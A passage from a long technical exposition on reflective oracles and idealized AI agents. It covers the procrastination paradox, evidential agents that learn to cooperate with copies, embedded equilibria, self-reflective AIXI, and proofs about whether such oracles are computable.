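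First, the successor must use the same oracle as the agent. Suppose the successor is the machine M = O(M, 0.5), and the agent gets 0.7 if M outputs 1 and nothing if M outputs 0. The agent's oracle may always answer 1 to M's query, in which case the agent hands over control. But if the successor uses a different reflective oracle that always answers 0, M outputs 0 and the agent gets nothing.

Second, the agent must know the successor's code, or at least have correct probabilities for it. If the code has a 10% chance of containing a fatal error, handing over the job is worth 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63, which is still better than 0.6. At 20%, it is worth 0.56, so the agent should do the job itself.

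Third, the simulated world must be certain to halt, as in the single-agent theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. If the successor runs forever and W(1) waits for it, E never halts either. The oracle may then give any answer, so the agent may hand control to a program that never does anything.

### The procrastination paradox

A related failure can occur even when every program halts. The procrastination paradox involves an infinite sequence of agents, one for each time step, whose only goal is that one of them eventually presses a button. Each agent reasons that it doesn't need to press, because the next agent or a later one will. If they all reason like this, nobody ever presses.

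*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the oracle allows this outcome. Let Aᵢ output 1 if agent i presses the button, and let Bᵢ represent whether agent i or any later agent presses it. Agent i has to press if there is any chance that no later agent will, so it queries the oracle with (Bᵢ₊₁, 1) and presses if the answer is 0. Bᵢ can't run all the later agents, so it samples from the completion of the machine that outputs 1 if Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ does.

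Suppose Bᵢ output 1 with probability less than 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, so agent i would always press the button and Bᵢ would always output 1, which is a contradiction. Every Bᵢ therefore outputs 1 with probability 1. Any choice by the agents is then consistent, including none of them pressing. The oracle is correct about what each machine Bᵢ outputs, but Bᵢ no longer represents what happens to the button, because its definition refers to Bᵢ₊₁, which refers to Bᵢ₊₂, and so on forever.

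Reflective oracles developed from Christiano's probabilistic logic, which fails in a similar way. Both let every agent in an infinite sequence trust the next, which is what researchers want from tiling, but neither guarantees that this trust is justified.

A reader of the post points out that the argument is an induction without a base case. If the sequence has a last agent, that agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button. The same is true if every agent must give its successor a lower number on a countdown. Another reader doubts that the paradox matters, since infinite postponement seems unlikely in real life. The reply is that a person would see immediately that somebody has to press the button, so the model misses something about how people reason.

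Fallenstein suggested keeping the infinite sequence but requiring that sufficiently late actions have little effect on utility. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 now and half as much with each step of delay. If agent i waits, its situation is worth half as much as agent i + 1's. If everyone waits forever, the values have to double at every step. They can't exceed 1, so they must all be 0, and an agent that compares 0 for waiting with 1 for pressing will press. Without the discount, waiting leaves the value unchanged, so every agent's situation can have the value 1 even though nobody ever presses the button. Reflective AIXI's discount weights, which have a finite sum, rule out such unfounded values in the same way.

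The post's author expects that one could prove a general optimality result along these lines, but isn't sure that utility should be discounted this way. Under such a discount, a wonderful civilization that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

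## What changes when an agent treats its own action as evidence?

The agents described so far compare actions by holding fixed everything that their choice does not cause. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each can find out that the other will make the same choice. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, and an agent's choice is evidence about what its copy will do.

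### The twin prisoner's dilemma

As before, a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If an evidential agent is certain that its copy will choose the same action, it expects 2/3 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The agent can prefer to cooperate even if it isn't certain that its copy will match it. Let c be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and let d be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth (2/3)c, and defecting is worth 1/3 + (2/3)d, so cooperating is better if c − d is more than 1/2. If the agent thinks its copy will match it 90% of the time, c is 0.9 and d is 0.1. It then expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting.

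For a causal agent, c and d are equal, because its choice has no effect on the copy, so it defects.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI can't get different values for c and d from evidence of this kind. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign probabilities only to percepts, so an action can't make one hypothesis more likely than another. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but with a separate mixture, and its actions give it no evidence about its environment.

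The alternative is a single mixture over whole histories, in which actions and percepts alternate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues published in November 2025, develops this idea at length. Their hypotheses are "universes". A universe λ assigns a probability to each next action as well as each next percept, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The mixture is

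ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h),

where h is a history and w(λ) is the weight of λ. The agent updates these weights on its own actions just as it does on its percepts.

Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In the first, the agent and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. Their choices are independent within each universe. If the agent cooperates, the first universe's probability rises to 0.9, so the copy cooperates with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. The difference is 0.64, so the agent should cooperate. The two choices are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

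Ordinary Solomonoff induction is a poor basis for such a mixture, because no program in its class can generate the actions of an agent that plans with it. It might also fail to predict the percepts, even if they follow a computable rule. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn a simple rule that covers only part of a sequence. For example, every second bit might repeat the bit before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. A normalized version of the mixture does learn such rules.

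Kusum asks whether the reflective predictor can learn them too. A short argument shows that it can with a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine follows the rule on every second bit and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This machine is one of the predictor's hypotheses, with some weight w, so the predictor gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the machine gives it. The two give the same probabilities to the remaining bits, so those probabilities cancel. The probability that the rule gives to its own bits is therefore at most 1/w times what the predictor gives them, wherever the remaining bits come from. In a joint history, the percepts can be the rule's bits and the actions can be the rest.

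### How the agent chooses

The agent that Meulemans and colleagues study uses the forecast ρ(e | h, a), the probability of the percept e given the history h and the action a. It uses these forecasts to plan its entire future and takes the best action, which they call an embedded best response. While planning, the agent ignores what ρ predicts about the agent's own behavior. A causal version of the agent would update its weights on percepts but not on actions.

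The forecast divides by the probability of the action, so that probability can't be zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

An action is informative only if the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are connected. Let w(π) be the total weight of the universes in which the agent has policy π, and w(ν) the total weight of those with environment ν. If every universe has weight w(π) · w(ν), the beliefs are "decoupled" and the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Otherwise, the logarithm of

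w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))

measures how strongly a universe λ connects its policy and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues call this the degree of functional similarity. If the policy and the environment each have weight 1/8 and the universe that combines them has weight 1/16, the ratio is 4 and the degree is 2 bits.

Connected beliefs can also improve prediction. The bound on a predictor's total error depends on the weight it gives the true universe, and in this example the bound is 2 bits lower with connected beliefs than with separate beliefs about the policy and the environment. A tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller error in every universe, but the joint predictor does at least as well on average over the prior.

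### Learning to cooperate with a copy

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. The agents see each other's actions but don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Both break ties by the same fixed rule, so they always act alike.

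Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does. If both players have defected k times, a shared policy predicted this with probability mₖ, while two independent policies predicted it with probability mₖ². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other agent is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ).

This probability equals c − d, so the agents cooperate once it passes 1/2. Suppose that α is 0.1 and mₖ is 0.05 + 0.95 · 2^−k:

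| Rounds of joint defection | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 |

The agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. But if α were 0.04, the probability would never rise above about 0.45, and they would always defect. Even an endless run of matching actions wouldn't convince them, because two unrelated policies that always defect would produce the same run. Identical agents can therefore end up with 2/3 or 1/3 per round, depending on their prior.

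### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. A subjective embedded equilibrium has two conditions:

- Each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's own mixture.
- Each player's mixture gives the right probabilities for what the player will do and observe.

In the ε version, the second condition allows the probability of any event to be off by at most ε.

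In the exact version, a player may be certain not to take some action, so the players need another way to define their beliefs about what would follow it. Meulemans and colleagues take the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which every action is possible. For example, a player might believe that both players cooperate with probability 1 − r and both defect with probability r. As r shrinks to zero, defection becomes less likely, but the player still expects that if it defected, the other would too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the player instead believes that each defects independently with probability r, the limiting play is the same, but the player expects that the other would still cooperate if it defected, so defecting looks better.

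An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by giving all players a common distribution q over the universes possible in their situation. For example, if the players are known to be copies, q might include only universes in which they have the same policy. The players use the true probabilities for actions that may occur and q for actions with probability zero. Each policy must be a best response to these probabilities. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded. In a repeated game, every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a q that keeps the other players' policies fixed.

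Embedded equilibria also differ from correlated equilibria, where a mediator gives the players matching instructions. A player who considers disobeying the mediator assumes that the others will still follow their own instructions. In an embedded equilibrium, disobeying can be evidence that the others will act differently too.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that play converges to a subjective embedded equilibrium under four assumptions:

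- The players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs, and see every action.
- Each player's mixture has a grain of truth, meaning here that it dominates the real universe, including the player's own policy.
- Each mixture has a grain of uncertainty.
- Each player always takes an embedded best response.

Then, for any ε, there is a time after which the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game with probability above 1 − ε. If they all use the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. The proof extends Kalai and Lehrer's argument to forecasts that include each player's own actions.

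A reflective oracle provides the grain of truth, as it does for reflective AIXI. The joint mixture covers every universe in which such agents interact through an environment that a machine with the oracle can run. In these more general universes, players may have private observations and may not know the payoffs. They converge to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium, in which each player's private history plays the role of the mediator's message.

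### Does simplicity favor worlds with similar agents?

The outcome for the two identical agents depended on α, the prior probability they assigned to being copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a large α. A program for a world with two identical agents describes the agent only once, so it is about half as long as a program for a world with two different agents of similar complexity.

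They support this with a theorem about Solomonoff-style priors. Such a prior connects policies and environments for any choice of programming language, with any oracle or none, and the degree of functional similarity can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and an environment containing a copy of it takes 1,050. A program for the whole universe can use the same code for the agent and its copy, so it may also take only about 1,050 bits. The degree of similarity is then roughly 1,000 + 1,050 − 1,050 = 1,000 bits.

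The theorem doesn't imply that α is large. A universe with a particular 1,000-bit policy and its copy might have 2^1000 times the weight of a universe with that policy and one particular unrelated policy of the same length. But there can be close to 2^1000 unrelated policies of that length, so the universes containing them may together have as much weight as the one with the copy. α depends on how many extra bits it takes to specify that two agents are the same rather than different. The agents in the example eventually cooperate if it takes four extra bits, which makes α about 0.059, but never do if it takes five, which makes α about 0.030.

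### The reflective universal inductor

Most of these results need only a mixture with a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative oracle that also provides one. It answers queries only about the forecasts of a single mixture ρ, which they call a reflective universal inductor. Given a query (b, p, h), the oracle must answer 1 if ρ gives the bit b a probability above p after the history h, and 0 if the probability is below p. It may randomize if the two are equal. The hypotheses in ρ are machines that use this same oracle, so ρ makes forecasts about machines that consult ρ.

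An agent can ask a reflective oracle about any machine directly, but the inductor's oracle provides only ρ's forecasts, so the agent has to predict an opponent from the history.

The two oracles treat endless runs differently. Suppose the only hypotheses are a fair coin and a program that never outputs anything, each with weight 1/2. At the first step, the inductor assigns probability 1/4 to 1, 1/4 to 0, and 1/2 to no bit appearing. The first bit to appear rules out the silent program, so 0 and 1 then have probability 1/2 each. A reflective oracle might instead complete the silent program so that it always outputs 1. The first forecast for 1 would then be 3/4, rising to 5/6 after a 1, although neither program favors 1.

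Such an oracle exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, but it may not be unique. The existence proof requires each machine to limit its oracle calls. This requirement excludes machines like W in the proof for reflective oracles, whose output probability can jump after a tiny change in the oracle. Agents that plan further ahead over time can respect the limit, and they converge to an approximate version of the embedded equilibria.

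A machine with the oracle can find any of ρ's forecasts to a chosen precision with a limited number of queries. No ordinary program can do this, because another program could then use the forecasts to keep ρ wrong forever, as in the earlier argument about Solomonoff induction. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are uncomputable and that practical approximations would probably lose the grain of truth.

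### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth had described a similar agent in July 2025, but the two lines of work were largely independent. Meulemans and colleagues came to the subject from research on how learning systems interact, and had done most of their work before Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor published their paper on reflective oracles.

Wyeth's agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts actions and percepts jointly using Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. It follows action-evidential decision theory, conditioning on each possible next action and choosing the one with the highest expected reward. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses only its next action and relies on its forecasts for its later behavior. The agent is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so the joint mixture includes the agent's behavior and learns to predict it.

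This lets the agent deal with interference that AIXI can't represent. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, described a game in which an agent can take one of ten prizes from a box, or get all ten by doing a very long computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the computer running the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI can't represent this danger, because it doesn't model itself as running on a computer. Wyeth considers the example weak, since a practical approximation of AIXI could learn from experience that long computations produce heat. In Wyeth's improved version, overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't choose, as radiation does to the cleanup robot.

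Self-reflective AIXI can learn to expect such faults, as long as machines with the oracle can run both the environment and the fault. Suppose a fault replaces the chosen action with a random one 5% of the time. The agent's history records what it actually did, so it learns how often its plans fail and allows for this. The fault also makes it try every action occasionally, so its estimates of their values become accurate. But if a fault always swaps two actions, the agent keeps choosing the one it wants and getting the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that is in control. An earlier variant of AIXI by Wyeth and Hutter can correct for such a swap because it works out what it originally chose at each step.

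The agent also needs to trust itself. If its forecasts exactly match the true environment combined with its own policy after every possible history, the predicted value of each later situation is the value of making the best choice there. Looking one step ahead then gives the same result as planning every step. The theorem that Wyeth later marked as broken was meant to show that approximate trust is enough. It requires the mixture to give at least 1 − δ of its weight to the true environment combined with the agent's policy, for some small δ.

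The agent on the island shows why this fails. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and 99% of its weight is on the true environment combined with this policy. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so the forecast of what follows a jump comes entirely from the other 1%. If the agent sinks in 80% of that remainder, jumping is worth 0.2, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent stays. It is right about its own policy but still misses the better outcome, however small δ is. The trust would have to extend to situations that the agent's policy never reaches.

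### Actions that the agent almost never takes

Copies that know their own policy face the same problem. Suppose two copies in the prisoner's dilemma know each other's program and share a reflective oracle, and each defects with a known probability s. Their oracle calls are independent, so if s is strictly between 0 and 1, an agent learns nothing new about the other's choice from its own. Then c equals d and defecting is better, which rules out any such s. Only certain defection and certain cooperation remain, and each depends on what the agent believes about an action that has probability zero.

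A little uncertainty ensures that these beliefs exist, but not that they are sensible. Suppose an agent is almost certain to cooperate. It might defect because the policy it shares with its copy is to defect, which has probability one in a million, or because its own hardware fails, which has probability four in a million. If the agent defects, a hardware fault is four times as likely to be the cause as the shared policy, so the copy will cooperate with probability 0.8. Defecting is then worth about 0.87, compared with 0.67 for cooperating, so the agent defects on purpose. Its copy does the same calculation and defects too.

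Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle never gives a finite history a probability of exactly zero. But learning can still push an action's probability close to zero, for example after an agent has read its own source code, and Wyeth regards what happens then as an open problem.

False beliefs about untried actions can support almost any behavior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. As with dogmatic priors, each player can believe that any other action leads to disaster, and it never learns otherwise because it never tries one. Evidential reasoning may make this worse, because the agent can also take a departure from its usual behavior as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to these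 agents, but leave this for future work.

This freedom depends on uncertainty about rewards. In a single prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, a player who cooperates with a defector earns nothing, while defecting would earn at least 1/3 whatever the other player did, so no beliefs can make that player's choice a best response.

### Correlation and influence

A causal decision theorist will object that the two identical agents' choices are correlated but don't influence each other. In every universe the agents consider, their simultaneous choices are independent given the history, and defecting earns 1/3 more than cooperating. Each agent cooperates only because its choice changes how likely it considers each universe, but the choice has no effect on which universe is real. The standard comparison is with a gene that causes both a desire to smoke and lung disease. If smoking itself were harmless,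 giving it up would be good news about one's genes but wouldn't prevent the disease.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is predicting, so it would predict less accurately if it ignored the evidence in its own choice. They describe the agent as acting as if its action determined which universe it lives in.

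Causal and evidential agents can accept the same joint forecasts, and agree that a copy usually matches its original, yet disagree about whether an agent should use those conditional probabilities to choose. Better predictions therefore don't settle the dispute. The evidential agents earn more against their copies, 2/3 each instead of 1/3, but the causal theorist can answer that either of them would have earned 1 by defecting alone.

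The agents can't settle it from their own observations either. Meulemans and colleagues describe a second pair of agents, who keep separate beliefs about their policy and their environment but include the hypothesis that the environment copies their actions. These agents also learn to cooperate if their prior on this hypothesis is high enough, because each falsely believes that its choice causes the other's, and nothing they observe contradicts this belief.

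Wyeth finds a similar equivalence for reflective oracles. The joint mixture and the product of separate mixtures for actions and percepts dominate each other, so their probabilities for any history differ by at most a constant factor. Both forecasts converge to the truth along the path the agent follows, but they may continue to disagree about actions it doesn't take. For games between agents known to have the same source code, Wyeth suggests choosing a special "cooperative" reflective oracle, but has not yet studied this.

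## Can a reflective oracle be computed?

No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers for some reflective oracles, but not for others.

The answers may be random, so computing an oracle means finding the probability that it answers 1 to each query. A program might do this at one of three levels:

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
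|---|---|---|
| Computable | Find the number to any precision we choose | π |
| Approximable from below | Produce guesses that never fall and converge to the number | The probability that a coin-flipping program halts |
| Limit-computable | Produce guesses that converge to the number but may rise and fall on the way | A Solomonoff forecast |

Each level includes the ones above it. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a program can simulate another program, guess "runs forever", and switch to "halts" if the simulation ends. The last guess is always right, but if it is "runs forever", nothing ever confirms it. In general, the limit-computable numbers are those that a program with a halting oracle can compute. Limit computability corresponds to the level Δ⁰₂ of the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter point out that this is the highest level an ordinary program can approximate.

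### Why no program can compute one

Suppose a program could compute a reflective oracle. We could then write a machine T that, without querying the oracle, computes the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (T, 0.5). An estimate within 1/3 of the true value is enough. T outputs 0 if its estimate is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

T always halts and uses no coins or oracle, so it always gives the same output. If T outputs 1, the oracle must always answer 1, so T's estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0, a contradiction. If T outputs 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. The liar avoids this because it uses the oracle's random answer, whereas T computes the probability behind that answer, and that probability is a fixed number.

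A program that imitated the oracle by flipping coins would run into the same problem, because another program could go through the possible sequences of flips and add up the probability of each answer until the total was almost 1.

No program can approximate a reflective oracle from below, either. Suppose one could approximate from below the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. Given a query, let S be a machine that makes the query and outputs the opposite of the answer, so S outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0. By approximating the oracle's answers about S, the program would eventually find every threshold below the probability that S outputs 1. It could therefore also approximate from below the probability that the oracle answers 0 to the original query. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the amount by which the estimates' sum falls short of 1 would bound the error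 in each, and the oracle would be computable.

T has to run long enough to compute the oracle's answer about T. The contradiction therefore disappears if the oracle answers questions only about machines that halt quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes such oracles as "explicitly computable".

### A search that converges

Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Fallenstein sketched the proof and Leike developed it. Wyeth and colleagues corrected a detail in 2025 and extended the result to larger alphabets.

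The proof describes a program that lists all queries in a fixed order and searches for consistent answers. At level k of the search, each candidate, called a k-partial oracle, specifies the probability that the answer is 1 for each of the first k queries. These probabilities are multiples of 2^−k. At level 3, for example, the possible values are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1.

The program checks a candidate by running the machines in its queries for at most k steps each, with the candidate in place of the oracle. The candidate's values are only approximate, so the check allows a margin of 2^−k. If a query has the value v, the machine gets the answer 1 with probability v − 2^−k and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k. A negative number here means probability 0. With the remaining probability, the machine stops without output. It also stops without output if it runs out of steps or makes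 a query that isn't among the first k.

These rules can only reduce the probability of each output, so the check produces lower bounds. The candidate must meet two conditions for each of its queries (M, p):

- If the lower bound for the output 1 is above p, the value must be 1.
- If the lower bound for the output 0 is above 1 − p, the value must be 0.

To give each machine a single crossover probability, Wyeth and colleagues also require that its values never rise as the threshold rises and that at most one value lies strictly between 0 and 1. All of this takes a finite amount of computation.

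The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a level-1 candidate that passes the check.
2. Look for an extension, which is a candidate at the next level that passes the check and changes each earlier value by at most 2^−(k+1), where k is the current level.
3. If there is one, move to it and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, go back one level and try a different extension there.

### The liar on a grid

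Suppose the liar's query at 0.5 is among the first three on the list, and the liar halts within three steps. At level 3 the margin is 1/8. If the query has value v, the liar outputs 1 with probability at least 7/8 − v and 0 with probability at least v − 1/8.

For any v below 3/8, the first bound is above 0.5, so the check requires the value 1 and the candidate fails. For any v above 5/8, the second bound is above 0.5, so the check requires the value 0 and the candidate also fails. Only 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 remain. At level 4 the margin is 1/16, and the same calculation leaves only 7/16, 1/2 and 9/16.

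This query doesn't force a search that chose 3/8 at level 3 to backtrack. The search can move up by 1/16 to 7/16, then by 1/32 to 15/32, and so on toward 1/2. Every infinite path through the search converges to 1/2, the only value a reflective oracle can have on this query.

The correction doubled the margin used in 2016. The proof requires that the lower bounds never fall from one level to the next. If a value drops from 1/2 at level 3 to 7/16 at level 4, the probability of getting the answer 1 in the check stays at 3/8 with the present margins. With the 2016 margins of 1/16 and 1/32, it would fall from 14/32 to 13/32.

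### Why the search settles

The existence theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle. Rounding its probabilities to the grid at each level produces an infinite chain of candidates that pass the check, each extending the one before. The search is an explicit procedure, but the proof that it never runs out of candidates depends on that non-constructive theorem.

Each level has finitely many candidates. If a candidate doesn't belong to any infinite chain, the search runs out of extensions to try after a finite time and abandons it for good. So the search eventually settles permanently on a level-1 candidate, later on a level-2 candidate, and so on. Once level k has settled, its values can still move by 2^−(k+1), then 2^−(k+2), and so on, but these changes add up to at most 2^−k, so the values converge.

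The limit is a reflective oracle. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above p, the lower bounds rise toward that probability and exceed p at some level. From that level on, the check requires the value 1. The same argument works for the output 0.

### No signal that an answer is final

An answer may stay the same for a long time and then change. Suppose a machine M runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. For almost a million levels, both lower bounds for M are 0, so any value for the query (M, 0.5) passes the check, and the search might use 0. When the check later requires 1, the search can't reach it through a series of small changes. It has to go back to the level where the query first appeared and discard everything it has built since.

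A machine that never halts will never force such a correction, but the search cannot distinguish it from a machine that is just slow to halt. No program can detect when each level has settled for good. If one could, another program could wait for each level to settle and then read off its values, so the oracle would be computable.

The search also becomes enormous almost immediately. For an oracle with binary outputs, level k has (2^k + 1)^k candidates:

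| Level | Possible values for each query | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 33 | About 39 million |
| 10 | 1,025 | About 10³⁰ |

The search doesn't have to visit all of them, but a single candidate at level 9 can have about 20 million extensions to check. Level 10 covers only ten queries, about as many as a binary search needs to find one machine's crossover probability to within 1/1024. The theorem shows how far reflective oracles are from being computable, but the search isn't practical for getting answers.

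### Why a reflective oracle need not decide halting

Leike and colleagues use the limit-computable oracle to prove that no single machine decides halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose a machine H did, answering correctly about each program with probability above 0.5. Querying any reflective oracle about H at threshold 0.5 would then always return the right answer. Machines with the limit-computable oracle could therefore reliably decide halting.

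If machines with this oracle could solve the halting problem, they could compute the oracle themselves. A machine would take the search's current guess for a query, write a program that halts if a later guess ever differs from it by more than 1/3, and check whether that program halts. If it never halts, the current guess is within 1/3 of the final value. Otherwise the machine would try again with a later guess, and it would eventually succeed because the guesses converge. The machine T from the proof of uncomputability could then estimate the oracle's probability for the query (T, 0.5) to within 1/3 and do the opposite, which is impossible.

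This argument rules out every possible H for any limit-computable reflective oracle. The reflective oracle described earlier, which records which programs halt, is not an exception because it can't be limit-computable, even though the halting facts it records are. It must also answer queries about the machines that use it, and those machines have a halting oracle.

Since a reflective oracle can record any probability distribution, and there are more distributions than programs, most reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

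### Guessing about programs that never halt

Leike and colleagues attribute the result about halting to the oracle's freedom to randomize, which removes information from its answers. However, an oracle with definite answers can have the same weakness if it is allowed to give any answer about programs that never halt.

*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* studies such an oracle. A consistent guesser takes an ordinary program that outputs 1, outputs 0 or runs forever. If the program halts, the guesser must return its output, and otherwise it may return either bit. Scott Aaronson, who named the problem, asked whether it is strictly easier than the halting problem. No program can solve it, but the post proves that no single machine can decide halting with every choice of consistent guesser.

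The proof compares two questions:

- Does a given machine halt when it has a halting oracle? By the usual diagonal argument, no machine with a halting oracle can decide this in general.
- Does a given machine halt with every consistent guesser? If it does, there is a formal proof that it does, and a program can find the proof by searching. A halting oracle can tell whether this search will succeed, so it can decide the question.

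If some machine could turn every consistent guesser into a halting oracle, we could translate any instance of the first question into one of the second. A halting oracle could then decide both questions, which is impossible.

A machine can use any reflective oracle as a consistent guesser by querying it at threshold 0.5. If a program never halts, the guess may vary between calls, but the machine can write down the first answer and reuse it.

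A comment on the post relates the result to the low basis theorem in computability theory. An oracle is low if an ordinary halting oracle can decide which machines halt when they use it. By this theorem, an infinite tree has a low path if a program can generate the tree and each branch splits in only finitely many ways. The comment notes that some reflective oracles are low, which follows because the tree of candidates in the search above is a tree of this kind. A low oracle is always limit-computable and can never decide halting.

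### Where the class of environments lies

If a reflective oracle is limit-computable, the environments that machines can run with it are limit-computable too. A program can approximate the environments' probabilities by binary search, using its current guesses about the oracle.

The class contains every computable environment and is strictly larger, because it also includes a mixture that dominates the whole class. Such a mixture learns to predict every computable source, which no computable predictor can do.

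The class also leaves out some limit-computable environments. One produces a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. If this environment were in the class, a machine could decide halting by estimating the probability of each bit.

### Comparison with ordinary AIXI

Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent can guide practical research only if it is limit-computable. Standard AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons.

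One reason is exact ties, where a program's choice between two actions may switch back and forth forever. The other is that the standard definition of value includes only futures in which the environment produces percepts forever, and it is very hard to determine which environments do. Leike and Hutter remove the second problem by calculating values one step at a time, so that rewards count even if the environment later stops.

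Level Δ⁰₃ in the table requires a stronger oracle that decides halting for machines with a halting oracle. Level Δ⁰₄ requires an oracle that decides halting for machines with that Δ⁰₃ oracle.

| Agent | Level known to be sufficient |
|---|---|
| AIXI, standard definition | Δ⁰₄ |
| AIXI, values calculated one step at a time | Δ⁰₃ |
| The same, but accepting any action within ε of the best | Δ⁰₂ (limit-computable) |
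| Reflective AIXI with a limit-computable oracle | Δ⁰₂ (limit-computable) |

For the agent in the second row, Leike and Hutter prove only that finding its actions is at least as hard as the halting problem. This doesn't rule out that the agent is limit-computable. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* lists AIXI's exact level as an open question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the ε in the third row can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

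Reflective AIXI avoids both problems and still takes an exactly optimal action. Its environments never stop, because the oracle completes them. The oracle also breaks exact ties, possibly at random, and a program's guesses about the probability of each action still converge. Such guesses also converge for the equilibrium strategies of informed agents and for the Thompson samplers that learn to play an approximate equilibrium.

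Reflective AIXI is therefore easier to approximate than standard AIXI, even though its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself. But it is optimal for a different mixture, which depends partly on the output probabilities the oracle assigns to machines that never halt.

### What all reflective oracles have in common

Many of the results above depend on which reflective oracle we choose, but Wyeth and colleagues prove that a machine with any reflective oracle can sample from every computable distribution.

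When a task has only one correct result, a reflective oracle doesn't always let a machine do more than an ordinary program. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in the early 1970s that, for any yes-or-no problem that no program can solve, a tree like the one in the search has a path that doesn't help to solve it. So for each such problem, including the halting problem, there is a reflective oracle with which no machine can solve it.

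Other tasks have many acceptable results, and different oracles may lead to different ones. With any reflective oracle, machines can guess consistently about programs, predict with a dominating mixture and play some equilibrium of a game. No ordinary program can do the first two. There is still no complete account of the tasks that every reflective oracle makes possible.

A reflective oracle may be limit-computable but is never computable. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* raises the question of how close to computable one can be. It also raises the question of whether every limit-computable solution of the grain of truth problem that covers all computable distributions can be expressed in terms of machines with a reflective oracle.

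## What can a reasoner with limited computing power use instead?

A reflective oracle is uncomputable because it has to be right about every machine, however long the machine runs. Ordinary programs can still predict one another if they deal with fewer machines or accept some errors.

### Machines with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* defines an oracle with a limit of C steps. It must answer correctly about any machine that uses this same oracle and is certain to halt within C steps, though as usual it may randomize if the machine's probability equals the threshold. It may give any answer about slower machines.

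The same limit has to apply along a whole chain of queries. Suppose instead that each machine's limit could grow with its input. Let E(n) be a machine that runs some long program A for n steps and outputs A's result if A has halted. If A hasn't halted, E(n) queries the oracle about E(2ⁿ) and outputs the answer. E(n) takes little more than n steps. But E(10) queries the oracle about E(1024), which queries it about E(2¹⁰²⁴), which can run long enough to finish almost any calculation. The oracle would have to pass the result back to E(10), so the limit would have no effect.

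A machine can only write queries of up to C symbols in C steps, so only finitely many queries matter. A commenter on the post objects that its existence proof isn't rigorous, but we can fix this with the finite game described earlier. We stop every machine after C steps and count an unfinished run as the output 0. The queries then form a closed set, no run makes more than C of them, and any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle. But the game is enormous. If C is 20 and each symbol is a bit, there are about 2.1 million possible queries and up to 86 million players.

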